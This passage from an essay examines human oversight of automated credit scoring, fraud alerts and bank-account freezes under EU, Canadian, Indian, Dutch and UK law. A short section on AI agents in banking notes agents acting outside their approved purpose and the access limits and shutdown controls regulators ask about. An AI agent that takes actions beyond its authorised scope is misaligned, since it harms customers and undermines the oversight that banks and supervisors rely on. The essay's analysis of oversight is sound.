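The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Mike cites, argues that when the stakes are high, organisations should use models people can understand from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. This is less of a sacrifice for lenders than it sounds, since Górski reports that banks often prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. A bank that still chooses an opaque model can test a changed-data statement by entering the changed data and running the model again. This shows whether the stated change would have reversed the result, but not whether other changes would also have done so or whether the model should use that data.

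### Justification instead of explanation

Górski wants lenders to justify refusals as a judge justifies a ruling, by citing the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, because technical weights give consumers nothing they can act on. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. She can't simply report that an expert has decided, but nobody expects her to describe the brain activity behind her decision.

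A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had applied at noon instead of three in the morning. She would then know what changed the result, but not why a lender should be allowed to count the hour against her. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to defend using the hour at all, as the Consumer Credit Directive's limits on data also require.

A justification can be sound and still have nothing to do with the refusal. If the software rejected the applicant because of the time of day, an employee looking through her file for a respectable reason may well find one, such as a short employment history. A judge's written reasons carry the same risk, but an appeal court can test whether they support the outcome, and the judge at least made the decision. The bank employee would be defending the software's decision with a reason that played no part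 in it.

Current law does not allow a justification to replace a truthful explanation. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B requires creditors to give their actual reasons. A justification is therefore useful only as an addition, and a reviewer can check whether it matches the explanation. If she removes the stated reason from the data, runs the model again and gets the same refusal, that reason alone did not decide the case, and the bank still has to find out what did.

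## Oversight duties on designers, firms and supervisors

An employee can rerun a model with one fact changed only if the software allows it. Its designers decide whether it does before anyone applies for a loan, so a law that regulates only the decision on the loan applies too late to influence the design. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates the system itself. It calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both.

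### What the designers must make possible

*Article 14* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as scoring small consumer loans with a model built for mortgages. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to adopt.

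The article also requires the overseer to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice a malfunction. If the bank's model is known to overestimate risk for people who have recently moved, she should be able to find this in its documentation. She also needs figures that would reveal new problems like it.

The bank employee overseeing the system also has to remain aware of automation bias, an unusual statutory requirement because it concerns her state of mind. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable her awareness, which it can do with training material or an on-screen warning. But the bank, as deployer, decides how many files she handles in an hour and whether her manager welcomes disagreement with the software.

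The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. For example, a predicted risk of 12% describes people with similar data and does not show that an individual applicant is careless with money. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any given case. If the software emails refusals as soon as it calculates them, the bank needs a way to reopen them.

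Finally, the person overseeing the system must be able to intervene or stop it, with a button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". For a machine tool that usually means standing still, while for a credit model it should mean that applications wait for staff. If the button made the website refuse every applicant, stopping the system could do more harm than leaving it on.

Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Proportionality, which normally limits what the state may do to a person, can therefore exempt the state from a safeguard.

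### Supervising the system or deciding the case

The overseer of a credit model needs all these abilities, but Article 14 of the AI Act does not require her to review any individual application. The main rule in Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to take part in each significant decision, which Baum and Laux call a gate, whereas Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene or stop the system.

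If the system refuses 450 of the 1,000 recent movers who apply in a month, instead of the usual 300, the overseer can see the increase in the monthly figures and have the model corrected. But a €900 debt wrongly listed as unpaid changes only one refusal among 10,000, and the overseer can't detect that error from the monthly figures.

A bank can therefore comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, if its software rejects applicants without human involvement and no exception covers the rejections. A bank whose loan officers carefully read every file may fall outside Article 22, but it still needs a system that meets Article 14, because the AI Act also covers software that only supports human decisions. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* describes the two laws as successive layers, with the GDPR requiring meaningful human participation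 and the AI Act adding requirements on the overseer's competence, training and authority.

The applicant can enforce her right under Article 22 of the GDPR in court. Article 14 of the AI Act is a product requirement that public authorities enforce, and she may not even know who the overseer is. The AI Act gives her little directly, mainly notice that the bank is using a high-risk system and, where Article 86 applies, an explanation.

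### The bank's own duties

As adopted in 2024, the text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not mention time, though an employee with two minutes per file arguably lacks support. Deployers must also make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

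The Act treats banks as having met their general duty to monitor the system if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, which spares them from running two sets of controls. But those rules are scaled to the bank, and their main purpose is to keep it sound, whereas the Act's monitoring duty is meant to protect applicants. The concession does not cover assigning overseers, so even a small savings bank must assign someone with the competence and authority to intervene.

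Article 27 requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before first use. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty falls on public bodies, private firms providing public services, and any deployer that scores credit or prices life and health insurance. The assessment must describe:

- how, how long and how often the deployer will use the system;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer;
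- how people will oversee it;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer then sends the results to the authority that enforces the Act. However, nothing on this list requires the deployer to assess whether the benefit justifies the harm or whether a milder system would do. A bank could satisfy the article by reporting that its model will refuse many reliable borrowers and describing its complaints desk. The GDPR separately requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality before high-risk processing of personal data. The AI Act's assessment is meant to complement that one, so an authority that reads only the AI Act form could miss the most important question, which is whether the system is proportionate.

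### Credit scores are high-risk, fraud alerts usually are not

The Act lists two financial uses as high-risk: evaluating people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that credit scoring determines access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and can perpetuate discrimination.

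The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of what the list does and does not cover. The list covers a credit agency's scoring system even if another company uses the score to grant a loan or a flat. The agency is then the deployer and is responsible for oversight, although its staff never deal with the applicant. The list does not cover software that values collateral, watches existing borrowers for signs of default for the bank's internal purposes, or handles complaints about refusals without reassessing the person's creditworthiness.

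Providers can exempt some listed systems that perform only minor tasks, such as translating a benefit claim. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) exclude profiling from this exemption, so a credit-scoring system cannot use it. A bank may instead argue that its model is not AI. Commission guidelines of February 2025 can be read as placing long-established methods such as logistic regression outside the Act's definition, and many ordinary scorecards use logistic regression. This result would be odd, because being refused a loan affects an applicant the same way whichever method produced her score.

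The credit scoring entry expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. There are sensible reasons for this, since the law requires banks to look for fraud and its victims are often their own customers. But a fraud alert, like a low credit score, can lead a bank to refuse someone a loan, and the applicant may find the alert harder to dispute because banks are reluctant to reveal what triggered it.

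Providers could also relabel credit-scoring systems as fraud detection to use the exclusion, since one program can estimate the risk of both fraud and default. According to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, the Commission's draft guidelines apply the exclusion only where fraud detection is the system's main purpose. Anti-money-laundering systems are usually not on the high-risk list either, unless the provider also intends them for credit scoring. William Fry also notes that there is no fraud exclusion for life and health insurance pricing.

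Public authorities get no such exclusion when they look for welfare fraud. In one of the Commission's examples, software flags suspicious claims for sickness benefit and a caseworker investigates. The Commission considers the software high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. That reasoning applies equally to a bank's fraud alerts, so the different treatment reflects the legislature's choice more than a difference in harm.

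These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law entered into force to reduce the regulatory burden and address implementation problems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new date for the uses discussed here is 2 December 2027. A transitional rule generally exempts systems already in use by then until somebody significantly changes their design, with a separate deadline for public authorities. A lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore avoid the duties for years.

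### Canada's four levels

The EU divides systems into high-risk and the rest, while Canada's federal government uses four levels and sets the human role according to the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, not banks. It also covers software that only assists an officer, as the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains, so a department cannot avoid it by having someone click "confirm".

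The directive's 2023 text ranks decisions from level I, which have little or no impact and only brief, reversible effects, to level IV, which have very high and often irreversible impacts. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must intervene at specific points in the process and a human must make the final decision. Other duties also increase with the level. From level II up, the department must have outside experts review the system, and a level IV system needs the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

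Departments find their level by completing the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A risk score of up to 25% of the maximum means level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score.

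Canada's immigration department rated its software for sorting visitor visa applications from abroad at level II. The software can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. Level II did not require the department to reserve refusals for officers.

A less cautious department could use the deduction to let software make final decisions. Suppose software that reduces disability benefits has a risk score of 54%, which is level III, so it may not make the final decision. The department has consulted widely, tested its data and written good documentation, so it earns the deduction. The score falls to 54 × 0.85, or about 46%, which is level II, and the software may now make the final decision.

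This has some logic, since a well-tested system makes fewer mistakes. But testing does not make a mistake easier to reverse for someone who has lost her carer in the meantime. It would be safer if good preparation reduced only the paperwork and the human role depended on the harm alone. The department also answers the questions itself, and when a few points decide whether it has to pay for staff, it has a reason to answer in its own favour.

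### What financial supervisors ask

Financial supervisors had rules for statistical models long before the AI Act, because a bad model can lose a bank a great deal of money. Their recent texts on AI differ in legal force and in which factors make their requirements stricter.

| Text | Status | What its demands grow with |
|---|---|---|
| EU insurance authority's opinion, August 2025 | Explains existing law to national supervisors | The insurer's business and the AI system's risk |
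| European Banking Authority's review of the AI Act, November 2025 | Compares the Act with banking law and adds no duties | Existing banking rules |
| Canada's Guideline E-23, September 2025 | Supervisory guideline, effective 1 May 2027 | A risk rating for each model |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines, November 2025 | Published as a proposal | The firm's size and activities, and the impact, complexity and importance of each AI use |
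| Indian central bank committee's framework, August 2025 | Recommendations | The risk of each AI use |
| US guidance on model risk, April 2026 | No enforceable standards | The bank's size and the model's importance to it |

The European Banking Authority found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and banking law and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The insurance authority had more to add because the Act leaves out much of what insurers do. According to William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems*, its opinion applies existing insurance law, without new requirements, to AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk. For example, software that sets a customer's health insurance premium is high-risk under the Act, but software that checks whether the insurer should pay for her operation is not, so insurance law must provide most of the rules for the second kind.

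Canada's supervisor, OSFI, wants banks and insurers to rate each model's risk and suggests factors such as customer impact and the model's autonomy. Singapore's proposal includes a similar factor, how much a firm relies on a system. In both countries, a small firm with a powerful system can face substantial demands.

The Indian committee was more concerned with encouraging adoption. It recommended that supervisors be lenient about a first mistake if the firm had taken proper precautions, but that the firm remain liable for customers' losses. This is reasonable, provided customers can find out that a system caused their loss.

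American supervisors have moved furthest towards flexibility. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces joint guidance that replaces a 2011 text. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that they can still act where poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on legal compliance as well as the bank's safety.

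### Whom scaled regulation protects

The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025), commenting on a draft of the insurance opinion, raised the case of a small insurer that might use an AI system for claims that could seriously affect its customers' lives. It asked whether the insurer's duties should depend on its size or on the system's effect on people. After the final opinion, the association (2025) favoured considering both.

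A bank's size is relevant even from the customers' point of view. Suppose an independent test of a scoring model costs €50,000 and would uncover an error that would otherwise wrongly exclude 3% of applicants for a year. The test would spare 15,000 people at a bank with 500,000 applicants, at a cost of €3.33 each, but only 150 people at a bank with 5,000 applicants, at €333 each. If a supervisor demanded the same test from both, it might drive the small bank out of lending, which would not help its applicants.

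But small lenders often buy their models. If a hundred banks of that size use the same software, a single test for all of them again costs €3.33 per person spared. Exempting each bank because it is small would leave 15,000 people unprotected, as many as at the large bank. The law should require the provider to test the software, as the AI Act broadly does, and let the small banks rely on the result while checking that it fits their own customers.

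Even strict supervision of large banks can overlook applicants. Since a bad loan costs a bank far more than a wrongful refusal, a supervisor concerned with the bank's soundness will worry much more about wrongful approvals. The usual test of a model, which compares its predictions with what happened, also misses wrongful refusals, because a bank does not normally learn whether someone it refused would have repaid.

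The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also defines a model's importance from the bank's point of view, based on the model's exposure and purpose, and recommends closer oversight of more important models. A model that decides on $500 loans may be minor to a bank with $100 billion in assets, even if a family needs the loan to repair its car. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, instead recommends oversight in proportion to the risk for individuals and society.

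Scaled regulation thus mainly spares firms when duties depend on their size or their own possible losses, but it can protect customers when duties depend on how a mistake affects them, as with Canada's levels for government software. The EU has assigned much of the AI Act's enforcement in finance to national financial supervisors, who are used to the first approach. The European Central Bank (2026) has asked about the information these authorities should pass to it for its supervision of banks' soundness. Applicants would benefit if information also flowed the other way, such as when bank examiners who find a faulty scoring model tell the authorities responsible for the people it refused.

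### AI agents that act between approvals

Most of these rules assume that a system produces an output and somebody then uses it. An AI agent, usually built on a language model, carries out a task through a series of actions that it chooses itself. A bank might use one to deal with customers who have fallen behind on their loans. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up her account, moves a payment date and adds a late fee.

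Having a person approve every action quickly becomes unworkable. If an AI agent takes 40 actions for each of 500 customers a day, staff have to approve 20,000 actions. At ten seconds each, that takes about 56 hours, a full day's work for seven employees. Leaving the agent unsupervised is also risky. If each action is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only about 67% of customers get through all 40 actions without a mistake.

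Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that in October 2026 American regulators were asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how they can shut an agent down. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Those plans matter if an agent or a cyberattack disrupts a whole bank, but they do little for a single customer charged a wrong fee.

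The April guidance on models excludes generative and agentic AI, so the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the framework suggests human approval for consequential decisions, limits on what agents can access, and records that let staff reconstruct what an agent did. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. An examiner may also treat an action outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable.

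This is better than counting approvals, because it directs attention to the few actions that can do serious harm. But the framework creates no new requirements and mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. Supervisors have also made it harder for their examiners to criticise banks, and in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged them to reverse those policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

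How well an agent's limits protect customers also depends on whose losses the bank considers when it sets them. Mayer Brown suggests, as an example for contracts, a customer service agent that may answer questions and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability. All three prohibited actions would cost the bank money. Limits meant to protect customers would also require an employee to consider the case before the agent added a fee or rejected a request for more time to pay. If an employee has approved only the agent's general instructions, nobody has considered the individual customer's case, and a rejection that significantly affects her is still a solely automated decision.

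## Automated freezing and closing of bank accounts

Banks also use software to monitor existing customers' payments for signs of fraud and money laundering. An alert can lead to a frozen or closed account, which can leave a customer unable to pay the rent. Most of these systems are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so customers depend mainly on data protection law, contract law and the rules against money laundering.

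### From an unusual payment to a closed account

A monitoring system compares payments with what the bank expects of the customer. The Dutch online bank bunq starts each new customer with a "regular user profile". Its limits include an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of at most €10,000, according to *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, a summary by the law firm Allen & Overy. Monitoring systems generally raise an alert when an account departs from the expected pattern, for instance because forty strangers pay in small sums within a week and the money leaves the same evening.

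If an employee thinks the alert should be investigated, the bank asks the customer for documents, such as a payslip or a contract of sale, and may block the account while it waits. If the bank suspects a crime, it must report the suspicion to the national financial intelligence unit, an office that analyses such reports and passes its findings to investigators. If the bank cannot complete its checks on the customer, it must end the relationship.

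Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on when an employee gets involved. The Dutch magazine Computable reports on a dispute between the bank bunq and a customer named De Winter. The court found that an algorithm had produced an alert without human intervention, but that the alert alone had no effect. An employee decided to open an inquiry. Staff then requested documents, blocked the accounts (too early, in the court's view), read what De Winter sent and lifted the block. A bank could not use this defense if its software blocked accounts as soon as it raised an alert.

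### bunq against the Dutch central bank

The law requires a bank to establish why a customer wants an account. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, thought that bunq did not do this when it gave every customer the same profile, and in 2019 it instructed bunq to change its method. Unusually for a bank, bunq took its supervisor to court.

On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled that the law does not prescribe a method. According to Vixio's *'A Historic Day'*, bunq had explained in detail how its AI-based approach worked and why it reduced the risk of money laundering, and DNB had not proved that the approach broke the law. However, DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) notes that the tribunal upheld breaches of the duties to investigate the source of customers' money, identify the ultimate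 owners behind customers, and take extra care with politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions).

In its press release, bunq argued that DNB's preferred method, asking account holders, relied on the honesty of fraudsters. Launderers can easily lie on a form, but the form also lets an honest customer mention that she expects an inheritance. Without the form, the software may detect only a sum that does not fit her profile. The tribunal ruled that a bank may use AI to meet its duties to the supervisor, but it did not have to decide how accurate the AI must be before the bank freezes someone's money.

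### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its system flags 90% of the launderers and 1% of the other 999,000 customers. It therefore raises 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the people it flags are launderers.

Let *b* be the share of customers who launder money, *s* the share of launderers the system flags, and *f* the share of other customers it flags. The share of alerts that are correct is then *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, even a small *f* can produce far more false alerts than true ones.

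| | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Catches every launderer | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

Reducing the false positive rate helps flagged innocent customers a great deal, as does careful review by employees, whereas catching more launderers barely helps them. If employees recognise 90% of the flagged launderers and clear 95% of the flagged innocent customers, about 810 launderers and 500 innocent customers remain under suspicion, so 62% of those still suspected are launderers. At 30 minutes a file and €30 an hour, this review would cost about €163,000, or 16 cents for each of the bank's customers.

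Suspicion usually justifies only a closer look. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, states in its preamble that a suspicious transaction "is not an indication of criminal activity".

### Freeze, hold or delay

Banks have a good argument for letting software act before an employee reviews the case. Banks in the euro area must offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds. A fraudster can move stolen money through several accounts in minutes, so it may be gone by the time an employee looks at the alert the next morning. Warning customers first would give guilty ones time to empty their accounts. The High Court of Kerala, in India, accepted much of this reasoning. According to Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026* (2026), it allowed banks to block outgoing payments from a suspicious account without prior notice, provided they notify the account holder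 afterwards.

The bank in the example could respond to an alert in any of these ways:

| Response | Effect on an innocent customer |
|---|---|
| Freeze the whole account for ten days | No access to any money, including wages |
| Hold only the flagged payment for ten days | One sum is unavailable |
| Delay the flagged payment for a day while an employee reviews it | One payment arrives late |

All three stop the payment within seconds, so the need for speed is no reason to prefer a freeze. A freeze does stop more criminal money: €900,000 more if each of the 900 launderers would otherwise move another €1,000 during the ten days. Under the strict wording of the necessity test, the freeze passes, because holding one payment does not serve the aim "as well".

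The freeze does much worse at the balancing stage. It stops an additional €900,000, but it leaves 9,990 innocent people without access to their money for ten days each. That is about €9 of criminal money stopped for each day that an innocent person cannot buy food or pay a bill. To accept the freeze, a court would have to give very little weight to the harm those people suffer.

The choice between holding and delaying a payment is more evenly balanced. If the average flagged payment is €2,000 and reviewers miss 90 of the 900 launderers, a one-day delay lets €180,000 through. A ten-day hold might stop that money if a longer inquiry exposed the remaining launderers, but each innocent customer would wait nine more days. A late payment is a nuisance for most people, but it is serious if the payment is the deposit on a flat. The bank should therefore release the payments it clears on the first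 day and continue to hold only the doubtful ones.

A full freeze is easier to justify when the alert concerns the whole account. If a week-old account receives no wages and only passes on strangers' money, holding one payment leaves the account open to receive the next victim's money. If the account does receive wages, the bank could instead cap withdrawals at an amount that covers rent and groceries.

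Narrow measures are also easier to defend afterwards. Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, considered a case in which a bank had stopped a customer's €7,000 payment to a cryptocurrency platform because it suspected fraud. Kifid allowed the bank to keep the block in place until the customer had activated a new card and PIN, and rejected his claim for the investment returns he said he had missed.

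### Indian courts on whole-account freezes

Several Indian High Courts have ruled on the choice between freezing an entire account and holding only the disputed amount. When someone reports a fraud on the national cybercrime portal, police may ask banks to block the money in any account it has reached, including that of a shopkeeper who sold something to the suspect. Banks have often responded by freezing the entire account.

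The jewellery company Malabar Gold and Diamonds had about 8 million rupees on hold by March 2025 after a complaint against one of its customers, ThePrint reports. In January 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the government's cybercrime centre to have the company's accounts released. The court considers freezing a whole account because a small suspicious sum passed through it "a disproportionate and arbitrary exercise of power", particularly when the holder is not a suspect (SCC Online, 2026).

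Accounts can be frozen over very small sums. LiveLaw (2026) reproduces a High Court order about a person who could not use their salary because of a suspicious 1,100 rupees (roughly €10). The judges held that the freeze seriously harmed the person's constitutional right to livelihood and dignity, and limited the freeze to the disputed amount.

Other High Courts reached similar results. Financial Express' *HC rules against freezing of cyber fraud accounts* (2025) reports that the Bombay High Court allowed investigators to place a hold on the disputed amount but not to freeze the account. According to Supreme Today's *Frozen Assets Unthawed*, in deciding ten petitions together in April 2026, the Allahabad High Court did not require advance notice but limited freezes to the tainted money. LiveLaw explains that the court allowed a wider hold where evidence links the remaining funds to the offence.

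In *Balaji Enterprises v RBI*, the High Court of Rajasthan turned these principles into guidelines. Bar and Bench's *Rajasthan High Court lays down rules to prevent indiscriminate freezing* reports that a freeze should ordinarily cover only the sum in question and leave the rest of the account usable. LiveLaw's *Rajasthan High Court Issues Guidelines To Combat Blanket Freezing Of Bank Accounts* adds that a bank must not "mechanically" turn a request about one transaction into a blanket freeze. The bank must also make clear whether a restriction comes from the police or from its own checks, which tells the customer whom to challenge.

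The guidelines also direct banks and investigators to follow the complaints process in the Ministry of Home Affairs' national procedure, dated 2 January 2026. Four days later, India's Supreme Court agreed to examine a petition for a uniform procedure. According to LexisNexis' *SC agrees to take up plea for SOP on freezing, de-freezing bank* (2026), the petitioner wanted a written, reasoned order for every freeze, and notice to the account holder within 24 hours.

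These rulings work well when a complaint specifies a sum, because the bank can hold that amount and protect the complainant about as well as a full freeze would. A monitoring alert about a pattern of payments may not identify a sum, so the bank has to decide how much to hold.

The length of a freeze matters as well as the amount frozen. The Delhi High Court (2026) held that authorities could not freeze accounts indefinitely without contemplating any inquiry. The case concerned a disputed payment of 20,000 rupees for visa services, which nobody denied had taken place.

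### What EU law will require from July 2027

Article 76(5) of the new EU regulation lets banks take decisions by automated processes, including AI, on three conditions:

- **Data.** The system may use only data that the bank obtained through its checks on customers, which include monitoring their transactions.
- **Human intervention.** Certain decisions require "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. They are decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to make the checks on a customer stricter or looser.
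- **Explanation and challenge.** The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report to the financial intelligence unit.

The regulation applies from 10 July 2027, or two years later for professional football clubs and football agents, which it also covers.

For account closures, this is stricter than the GDPR's exception for contracts, which requires human involvement only if the customer asks for it. The article does not specify when the intervention must happen. But if the intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is right, an employee should consider the case before the bank closes the account.

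Article 76(5) covers freezes less clearly. An "occasional transaction" is one for somebody who has no continuing relationship with the bank, so the list does not mention stopping an existing customer's payment or blocking her account. A bank could argue that its software may do both without an employee's involvement. But the GDPR still applies, and a ten-day freeze would usually affect someone significantly. The bank might then cite Article 76(5) as the law that authorises the automated decision, though a court could doubt that the provision contains suitable safeguards, because it does not guarantee human intervention for freezes. It would be simpler to treat a long freeze as a decision not to maintain the relationship.

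The regulation also limits how far a false alert can spread. Banks may share information about high-risk customers in supervised partnerships, but they may pass on AI-generated information only if people adequately oversaw the process that produced it. A bank that receives a warning must assess it before closing an account. Without this rule, one bank's false positive could lead every bank in the partnership to close a person's account.

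### Reasons a bank may not give

A customer who knew that the bank had reported her might move her money or destroy evidence. Article 73 of the regulation therefore forbids banks from telling customers that they have made or will make a report, that they have assessed a transaction for suspicion, or that a money-laundering analysis may be under way. But suspicion is often why a bank closes an account, so explaining the closure honestly could break the law.

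In Kifid (2025), a man opened an account with bunq in February 2024, and five weeks later bunq closed it because of "unusual activities". The bank held his money, €14,000 that he said he had inherited, for four months. When he asked why, bunq replied that the law required secrecy. Kifid ruled that existing Dutch law protects the secrecy of a report of unusual activity but does not oblige a bank to hide its reason for ending the relationship. It found the closure invalid because bunq had not shown that it had grounds to suspect him.

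The man did not get the file on the inquiry, because it might have revealed what triggers the monitoring system. Kifid followed a 2024 judgment by the District Court in The Hague. According to A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case*, the court allowed bunq to withhold data for the same reason. Kifid considered it enough to tell the man that his payments had triggered an alert and that the bank had then opened an inquiry.

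Even that short explanation may become unlawful in July 2027, because it reveals that the bank assessed his transactions. Banks will have to give reasons another way. They could describe the payments and the contract term they breach ("you received forty transfers from strangers, and our terms forbid business use") without mentioning any assessment. That would also be more useful to the customer, who could show that the senders were colleagues contributing to a leaving present.

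A bank can also hear the customer's side without revealing a report, by asking where the money came from and what it was for. In another Kifid case, a man wanted to send about €9,300 to Brazil for an apartment. He explained the payment and says he supplied the purchase contract, but bunq closed his account within days. Kifid (2026) held that bunq had to prove its right to block and close the account. Bunq had offered little more than a statement that his use of the account did not fit its terms. Kifid ordered bunq to restore the account and pay him €3,029.80 for the cost of using another bank.

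Placing the burden of proof on the bank limits the harm caused by secrecy. The bank may withhold its reasons, but it then risks losing the case. Giving reasons can succeed, as when Kifid (2026) accepted bunq's closure of an account because of cryptocurrency investments and signs of misuse. However, the customer in the €14,000 case had chosen a procedure that leads to a non-binding ruling. Few people who cannot access their wages can wait months for any ruling, binding or not.

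If the dispute concerns the report itself, the customer can ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank handled her data lawfully. The authority may tell her the result without showing her the evidence. Banks must keep a record of each assessment for five years, even if they report nothing, so the authority has records to examine. But it cannot ask her about a payment if the question would disclose the suspicion, and she may be the only person who knows the innocent explanation. Secrecy is also less useful than it seems once the bank has frozen the account, since a real launderer will guess why. The regulation's three-day rule suggests a better balance. After reporting a suspicious payment, the bank must hold it but may let it proceed if the financial intelligence unit gives no contrary instruction within three working days.

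### What a mistake costs the bank

In May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for inadequately following up alerts in four high-risk files between January 2021 and May 2022. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) notes that bunq could not show why it had reported some transactions but not others with similar features. Bunq appealed in November 2025.

The fine was equivalent to €650,000 per file, while the man with the Brazilian apartment received about €3,000. If the bank in the example closed the accounts of all 9,990 innocent people it flagged, and one in a hundred won as much as he did, the bank would pay about €300,000. The comparison is crude, because DNB took bunq's earlier breaches into account and does not set fines per file, but it suggests why a cautious bank would close accounts on weak evidence. Legally requiring human intervention does not remove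 this incentive, because the employee who reviews the alert works for the same bank.

### British checks on benefit claimants' accounts

The United Kingdom has begun to enlist banks in checking who is entitled to welfare. The *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025* (2025) became law on 2 December 2025, and its bank-checking power took effect two months later under the *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* (2025). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can require banks to look for signs that the DWP has overpaid a benefit, through fraud or error, and to send it related account information. For example, savings above £16,000 could indicate an overpayment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, because people with that much saved cannot normally receive it.

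The DWP promised in its factsheet on the bill that a human would always be involved in any decision that may affect a benefit award or eligibility. This matters because a balance may have an innocent explanation, such as a compensation payment that the benefit rules ignore. An independent reviewer must also report on the power every year.

Campaigners object to the checks themselves as well as to possible errors. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Briefing for MPs* (2025) argues that banks will watch low-income families merely because they receive benefits. The group also expects more innocent families to face investigations, and warns of destitution when the department suspends or cuts their payments during an investigation. According to Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE's *Joint Briefing on Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill*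 (2025), members of Parliament from across the political spectrum shared concerns about the measure.

The power would probably pass the necessity test. The department could check only claimants it already suspects, but would then miss people who conceal their savings well. The balancing test is harder. The judges in the South Wales facial recognition case accepted that counting everyone affected may be right when someone challenges a statute. Here the statute itself exposes everyone who receives the benefits concerned to the checks, so a court should count them all, even though most lose only some privacy.

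A larger share of alerts should be correct in these checks than in a search for launderers, because overpayment is more common. If 20,000 of 1,000,000 claimants have too much in savings, a system with the same error rates as before would correctly flag 18,000 people and wrongly flag 9,800. About 65% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 8% for the bank. This makes the checks much easier to justify, but 9,800 people would still depend on an official to notice the mistake before their payments stop. The department's promise should therefore cover temporary suspensions as well as final decisions, because even if the final decision is correct, a family may be unable to buy food while waiting for it.

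## One refused loan under the laws of different countries

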